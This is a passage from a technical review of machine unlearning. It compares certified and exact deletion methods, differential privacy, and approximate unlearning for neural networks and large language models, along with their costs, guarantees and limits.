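SVHN was the harder case, because the network itself had learned from the private data. Guo and colleagues trained the network with differential privacy, then trained a linear layer that supports certified removal on its features. The ε values of the two parts add up. At a total ε near 0.1, enough for ten deletions, the combined model reached 71.2% accuracy, while a network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7%. The linear layer needs much less noise, so it can partly correct for the noise in the features.

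### The dispute over differential privacy

Differential privacy uses the same ratio as certified removal, but compares training with and without a record. A provider that trains with differential privacy can therefore satisfy certified removal by doing nothing when a deletion request arrives. Guo and colleagues accept this because there is little to remove if the model barely depends on any record. Certified removal doesn't require differential privacy, however. For example, deleting a record from a nearest-neighbour classifier is trivial, even though the classifier is not private at all.

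Bourtoule and colleagues rejected this route because a deleted record would still contribute something. By that standard, Guo and colleagues' own method also fails for everything except least squares. The criticism runs the other way too. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, in *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021), call the standard behind SISA the weaker one, because it asks only that retraining could have produced the model. (SISA does better than that if records go to shards independently at random.)

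Which side is right depends on the reason for deleting. A small ε is enough if the aim is to stop others from learning about Alice, but not if she has withdrawn consent for any use of her data, because her data still contributes to the model. Doing nothing also has a practical limit, because a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. A provider expecting 100 deletions therefore has to train with an ε a hundred times smaller.

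### How many records can go

Sekhari and colleagues measured this limit as deletion capacity, the largest number of records that an algorithm can delete while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible. With n records and d parameters, differential privacy alone gives a capacity of about n/d^(1/2), while their Newton method gives at least about n/d^(1/4). Ignoring constants, for a million records and 10,000 parameters, differential privacy alone allows 10,000 deletions and the Newton method allows at least 100,000.

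The improvement comes from using the deleted records. Deleting m of the n records moves the optimal parameters by about m/n, and an algorithm that ignores which records were deleted must add enough noise to mask that whole shift. A Newton step gets to within about m²/n² of the new optimal parameters, so the noise only has to mask the remaining error. The total noise across d parameters is about √d times the noise in each one. Keeping √d × m/n small gives the first capacity, and keeping √d × m²/n² small gives the second.

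Their method also doesn't need the training data at deletion time. It stores the Hessian, which takes d² numbers regardless of how many records there were, and subtracts the contribution of the records that users supply with their deletion requests. But no method can delete an unlimited number of records and still guarantee accuracy. If the data are coin flips and everyone with heads withdraws, even perfect retraining gives a bad estimate of the coin's probability of heads.

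These results assume that the loss is convex and that its slope and curvature change in a controlled way. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) object that the constants in these assumptions vary with the number of records, n, when a model has about as many parameters as records. Each record then contributes only about 1/n of strong convexity, the minimum curvature that the proof relies on. Substituting that value makes Sekhari and colleagues' error bound grow with n instead of shrinking.

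Zou and colleagues proved a better bound, but concluded that even a single deletion now required two Newton steps instead of one. A few months later an overlapping team, Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), proved in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* that one step is enough under a different definition of certified unlearning. Zou and colleagues required a strict ε with no δ, which led them to a type of noise whose total length grows in proportion to the number of parameters p. Pandey and colleagues used a definition suited to Gaussian noise, whose length grows with √p. For a million parameters that is roughly a thousand times less noise, enough to make up for the less accurate update from a single step. Their theorem requires the number of deletions to grow more slowly than n^(1/4), where n is the number of records. For a million records, n^(1/4) is about 32.

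Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, lifted that restriction for deletions that arrive one at a time. Their method can delete any fixed fraction of the data, with one to three Newton steps per deletion. One step is enough if the provider may keep a private, noise-free copy of the model and certifies each published model separately. Three steps are necessary under their settings if the provider keeps only the published model and certifies the whole sequence of releases together. The loss must still be strongly convex.

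### Why the Newton step stops short of language models

A neural network's loss has many valleys, and retraining may end in a different one from the old model's, which no Newton step will reach. The loss can also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, where the Newton step becomes enormous or goes uphill. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the second problem by penalising the cube of the step's length, which in effect adds curvature in every direction. This makes the step usable, but doesn't guarantee that the result is close to what retraining would have produced.

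The Hessian's size is a separate obstacle. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a language model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries and takes up about four million terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it by standard methods would take around 10²⁷ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training such a model on 20 billion tokens (pieces of words) takes about 10²⁰ operations, so the inversion would take millions of times as many operations as retraining.

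Shang and colleagues avoid inverting the Hessian by using the conjugate gradient method, which multiplies the Hessian by a series of vectors without storing the full matrix. But each exact product requires a pass over all the remaining data. Language models typically see most of their training text only once or a few times, so a handful of these products could take as much computation as retraining. Estimating the products from a sample would take less computation, but would add another error for the certificate to cover.

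### Certificates for neural networks

Several methods do not require convexity, and *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes variants that approximate the Newton step or update only the most important parameters. Most replace convexity with other assumptions. According to *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), even Rewind-to-Delete, which covers general non-convex losses, requires the gradient to change smoothly. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that Rewind-to-Delete's noise grows exponentially with the smoothness constant.

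Koloskova and colleagues' own method assumes nothing about the loss. It has three stages:

1. Scale the old model's parameters down to length C₀ if they are longer.
2. Take T training steps on the remaining data, limiting each gradient to length C₁ and adding Gaussian noise after each step.
3. Fine-tune on the remaining data without noise until accuracy recovers.

The deleted records play no part in any of this, so they can affect the result only through the starting point. The first stage limits how far apart the old model and a retrained one can be, and the limit on gradients controls how much further each step can separate them. The noise has to hide the rest. With learning rate γ and no weight decay, a sufficient variance is

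σ² = 9 log(1/δ)(C₀ + C₁γT)²/(ε²T).

The certificate compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same scaling and noise. It therefore does not measure accuracy, and a procedure that ruined both models in the same way would pass.

They tested this on networks with about 4,000 parameters for MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, deleting 10% of the data with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, reaching 40% accuracy took 10 passes through the data instead of 18 for retraining, and reaching 50% took 23 instead of 30. They also trained a small classifier on top of a frozen public network. It reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Accuracy with differential privacy never got above 20%, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

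Larger networks lose more accuracy. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of fine-tuning. For a fixed σ, the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is 33 times longer for their ViT-Tiny, which has 4.36 million parameters, than for Koloskova and colleagues' MNIST network.

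Dolgova and Stich also give a general reason why it is hard for methods with such certificates to beat retraining. The guarantee holds for any starting model, including one with random parameters. So if T steps from the old model reliably produce a good model, the same T steps from random parameters must do so nearly as reliably, which amounts to retraining in T steps. The argument applies to any method whose number of steps doesn't depend on the starting model, as long as training to a slightly less reliable result doesn't take much less computation. It doesn't apply to Newton methods for convex losses, because their error bounds depend on starting near the optimum.

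This casts doubt on Koloskova and colleagues' explanation for their savings, which was that the noisy steps preserved useful information from the old model. In the CIFAR-10 run they describe in most detail, weight decay halves the parameters at each of 30 steps, which shrinks the original values about a billionfold. The noisy steps may mainly have provided a better starting point for fine-tuning than the usual random one.

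Dolgova and Stich divide the parameters into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, which disturbs the model less at each step. They also replace the worst-case distance between starting points with an estimate of the actual distance between the old model and a retrained one. When they deleted a whole class from CIFAR-10, their method took 51 seconds and reached 83.4% test accuracy, while retraining took 46 minutes and reached 86.1%.

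The second change makes the certificate conditional on the estimate. They obtained it from ten pairs of training runs, each pair with and without some of the data. Ten pairs cannot rule out that the true distance exceeds the estimate one time in ten, whereas δ in their experiments was one in 100,000. Each different kind of deletion also needs a new estimate. Twenty training runs are practical for a small image classifier that will receive many deletion requests, but not for a large language model.

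## 2023 to 2026: can the guarantees reach large language models?

Recent surveys mostly conclude that these guarantees cannot reach large language models. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider even partial retraining too expensive for models with billions of parameters. They say SISA-style methods are rarely practical at that scale because such methods need a special training pipeline and much more storage. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, accept that these methods give verifiable guarantees, but point out that they cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained. Sharding would also leave each shard's model with less text to learn from.

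Storage is the weakest of these objections. For a model with 70 billion parameters, SISA's usual 20 shards and 50 slices would produce 1,000 checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, these would fill 140 terabytes and cost $2,800 to $8,400 a month to store at the prices Bourtoule and colleagues quoted. Resuming training exactly also requires the optimizer's working state, which might multiply the storage cost by seven, but that is still small compared with the cost of training. Running all 20 models for every answer would be a heavier burden.

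The main obstacle is the cost of retraining. Training Meta's Llama 2 70B in 2023 took about 1.7 million processor-hours on Nvidia A100s, according to *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024). At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $3.4 million per run, or about $41 million a year for a provider that retrains monthly. Developers seldom publish what their largest models cost, but a run with 100 times as much computation would cost $340 million at the same price.

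### What checkpoints save

Because language models are trained in so few passes through their text, early checkpoints can shorten retraining. In a single pass, a document has no effect on checkpoints saved before training reaches it, so the provider can restart from the last such checkpoint instead of from the beginning.

The saving shrinks as more documents are deleted. If K deleted documents lie at random positions in the run, they divide it into K + 1 stretches of equal average length, and the provider can keep only the first. On average, the provider has to repeat K/(K + 1) of the run, which is 50% for one document, 90% for nine and 99% for ninety-nine.

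Each copy of a text counts as a separate document. Removing a text that appears seven times in the training data means repeating seven-eighths of a training run. Sharding also helps less, because seven copies scattered at random over 20 shards land in about six of them. The provider must also find the copies first, which is hard when they are paraphrases.

A provider that knows which text people may withdraw can train on that text last. If all of it falls in the final 5% of training, no deletion requires repeating more than 5% of the training. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a narrower task, already follows this order.

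### Exact deletion of fine-tuning data

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, adapted SISA's slices to this setting. Their method, S3T, freezes the base model and trains only LoRA parameters, small matrices added to each layer. It trains the top layer's matrices on slice 1, the next layer's on slices 1 and 2, and so on downwards. If a deletion request concerns data in slice 3, the provider switches off every matrix trained on that slice and keeps serving the model without immediate retraining.

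A deletion from slice 1 would switch off everything in a version trained on that slice first, so S3T trains several versions beforehand with the slices in different orders. With four slices and four rotated orders, a deletion from slice 1 still leaves a version trained on slices 2, 3 and 4.

S3T's training scheme reduced accuracy only slightly on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Llama2-13B scored 51.6% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The main deletion tests used images. Across 1,000 deletion requests on CIFAR-10, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T, and full retraining took 25 times as long.

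After a deletion, the remaining model has never trained on the deleted record. But it has also lost what it learned from the other records in that slice, which a model retrained from scratch would still use. So S3T does not reach exact unlearning as defined here until the provider retrains.

*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) returns to subtraction, the idea behind Cao and Yang's saved sums. The provider fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model for each user, takes the difference between its parameters and the base model's, and adds up the differences. To delete a user, the provider repeats that user's fine-tuning to get the same difference, then subtracts it. This works only if the repeated run reproduces the original exactly, with the same random seeds, software and hardware. The provider also needs the user's data one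 last time.

The gains from fine-tuning disappear when many users' differences are added together. With 200 users on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, the merged model was no better than before fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues' fix, SIFT-Masks, draws a random sign for every parameter before training starts, and each entry in a user's difference must have that parameter's sign or be zero. A mask for each user records which entries are non-zero. Applying each user's mask to the merged model brought the average probability of the right answer on TOFU back to 99%. Because the signs don't depend on anyone's data, deleting one user leaves the other masks valid.

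The SIFT-Masks experiments used models of 700 million to 1.5 billion parameters and merged models from up to 2,500 users. If 500 users leave one at a time, retraining on everyone who remains takes about 125,000 user-sized training jobs, roughly 250 times the 499 that SIFT-Masks needs. The difference is smaller when measured in training steps, because one central run took up to 800 steps and one user's run took 20.

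Here the subtraction gives the model that the remaining users would have produced, apart from rounding. As with SISA, though, the guarantee does not cover the base model. Kuo and colleagues state that exact unlearning cannot apply to a model somebody else pretrained by ordinary means. Most of the disputed books, articles and personal details enter during pretraining, the initial run on a huge body of text.

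### Modules that a provider can drop

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) moves some of that text out of the shared model. It uses a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer holds several alternative blocks and a router picks which ones process each token. Shi and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner then trains one new expert on its own data, for 50 billion tokens, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. The finished model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters. Removing a dataset means deleting its expert and the matching row of the router.

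The shared parts never trained on the owners' data, so deletion gives the model that would have existed without that owner. An optional step to improve the router breaks this guarantee. Shi and colleagues pick public documents that resemble each private dataset and tune all the router's rows on them together. Because the private data influences which documents are picked, a trace of it could remain in the other rows after its expert is deleted. Skipping the step lowers the average score over 31 tasks from 52.4 to 51.3, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. A provider could instead repeat the tuning after each deletion, using 5 billion tokens each time.

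Isolating the datasets lowers performance. In a smaller comparison with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a model trained jointly on the same data, with twice the computation, averaged 51.5. FlexOlmo also avoids retraining only when it deletes a whole dataset. Removing one Reddit user's posts would mean retraining the Reddit expert, and removing a public web page would mean retraining the whole model from scratch.

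### Steering data into removable parts

Millions of separate experts would be unworkable, so two projects from 2026 train the shared parameters on all the data and try to store source-specific knowledge outside them.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each modified layer has 500 shared neurons, active for every article, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. An article's title determines which 100 sinks are active while the model trains on it. Shared neurons receive conflicting updates from every other article, while an article's sinks receive far fewer. The sinks therefore tend to learn the facts specific to that article first, leaving the shared neurons little to learn from them. To unlearn the article, the provider stops activating its sinks.

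In tests, the result closely matched retraining. Facts that the retrained model could not predict mostly disappeared, while facts supported by other articles survived. The model averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

But the evidence for this is experimental, and there is no proof. The shared neurons also train on the deleted article, and Ghosal and colleagues saw slight leakage into them when the sinks overlapped more. No article has sink neurons to itself, either. With 100 chosen from 8,000 for each article, each neuron serves about 75,000 articles. Switching off a mask leaves the weights in place, which matters if the provider has published them. Permanently zeroing the neurons removes those weights, but 55 randomly chosen deletions would wipe out half the pool.

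Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, targeted whole subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, so that a developer could offer dangerous knowledge only to trusted users. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. A batch of virology text always updates the virology module and updates the shared weights with a set probability (one-half in their 800-million-parameter model), so here too the shared weights learn directly from the restricted text. The restricted text could also affect the shared weights indirectly, because a fifth of the general batches ran with a random module switched on, and what that module had learned could affect the updates to the shared weights.

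GRAM nevertheless came close to models trained without the restricted text, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues also tested it with labels on only half of the training data. They scored each model by the fraction of the ordinary model's training that would give the same loss on the removed subject. Filtering out the labelled documents left a score of 0.85, because the model still learned the subject from the unlabelled ones. GRAM scored 0.60, apparently because a module that already specialises in virology also absorbs much of the unlabelled virology. Exact deletion covers only the records a provider can identify, so a method with no proof may remove more of a subject than retraining without the known documents.

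### Pretraining with differential privacy

Differential privacy, which can satisfy certified removal with no work at deletion time, covers the pretraining data without any modules.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way at Google. Training clips each example's gradient to limit its effect on each update, then adds noise to the total. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring the tiny δ, someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a sequence was in the training data could become at most 88% sure.

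The guarantee covers a single sequence, not a person or a whole document. A 10,000-token article spans about ten sequences. The training mixture could also include a document up to seven times, and each repeat counts separately. For seven sequences the general bound weakens to ε = 14, which permits near certainty about whether they were in the training data. In practice the model leaked much less. Sinha and colleagues prompted it with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and detected no memorised continuations, exact or approximate, whereas every non-private Gemma model had some.

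The model is much weaker than its non-private counterpart, Gemma 3 1B, and closer to GPT-2, from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (picking a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma also took a lot of compute to train, because private training needs very large batches to average out the noise. Its 100,000 steps of roughly 518,000 sequences each come to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through a 13-trillion-token dataset.

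*DP2Unlearning* (2025) combines the two approaches by pretraining on text protected with differential privacy, then running a separate unlearning step when deletion is requested. This cut the cost by nearly half compared with retraining. At Llama 2's scale, half the cost of retraining would still be well over a million dollars per batch of requests.

### Approximate unlearning of finished models

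Approximate methods start from an ordinary model and change its parameters directly. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses training on the unwanted text to make that text less probable. Used alone, it soon damages the model's other abilities, so a gentler variant, negative preference optimization (NPO), ties the updates to a reference copy of the model. Representation misdirection (RMU) instead pushes the model's internal activations on the unwanted text in a random direction, while holding them steady on other text. Most methods also include some training on text to retain. They all take a tiny amount of computation compared with pretraining, and none needs the Hessian.

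Evidence from 2026 suggests that much of the knowledge stays in the weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such methods on Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model that scored 83.2% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. RMU lowered the score to 44.1%, but 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning raised it to 78.3%, recovering 87% of the loss. Jin and colleagues' own method moves the knowledge into new experts and removes them. With this method, fine-tuning raised the score only from 32.4% to 42.8%. However, the method still needs RMU to clean up what remains in the shared weights, so it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either.

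Nobody retrained Qwen3.5 without the biology, so those figures do not show how quickly a clean model would learn it. Ghosal and colleagues made that comparison on a smaller scale, with the Harry Potter books. When they fine-tuned on part of the books, NPO's effect disappeared within ten steps, while a model that had never trained on the books learned much more slowly. On Wikipedia, NPO and gradient ascent also erased related facts from other articles about as fast as those in the target article. On CIFAR-10 images, *SoK* found that only one of three approximate methods stayed close to the retrained model under recovery attacks.

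Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that the methods work on the models people actually use. Qiu and colleagues argue that a retrained language model is generally unavailable even for comparison, and they set the more modest goal that the model should no longer retain the unwanted content and should keep everything else. Resistance to fine-tuning matters a great deal if the weights are public or if the person asked for their data to have no further influence, but it may hardly matter if a provider keeps its weights private and only wants the model to stop reciting someone's address.

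### When other documents hold the same content

Even perfect deletion may not achieve what the person requesting it wanted. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing data's influence from a model's parameters from suppressing content in its outputs. A developer could retrain a model without any copyrighted image of Spiderman and find that it still draws Spiderman, because it generalises from the rest of its training data.

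The same thing happens with exact wording. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers collected passages that a model could complete word for word, removed every training sequence that overlapped with them by a set number of consecutive tokens, and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed some of the passages, either because near-copies with shorter overlaps had stayed in the data or because the text was predictable. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar test on a 1-billion-parameter model, in which many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate. Shi and colleagues also found that a model not trained on their mathematics documents still reproduced 0.1% of them, compared with 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics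 expert included.

Exact unlearning guarantees only the model that the remaining data would have produced, so none of this is a failure of the method. If ten newspapers reported Alice's conviction and one article is deleted, a model retrained without that article should still be able to report the conviction. Whether that is acceptable depends on the request. Bogen and colleagues observe that a demand for erasure under European privacy law may have nothing to do with what a model outputs, while a copyright holder may care about little else. Output filters address the copyright holder's concern imperfectly and do not remove the deleted record's influence on the parameters, so a provider that receives both kinds of request needs both filters and unlearning.
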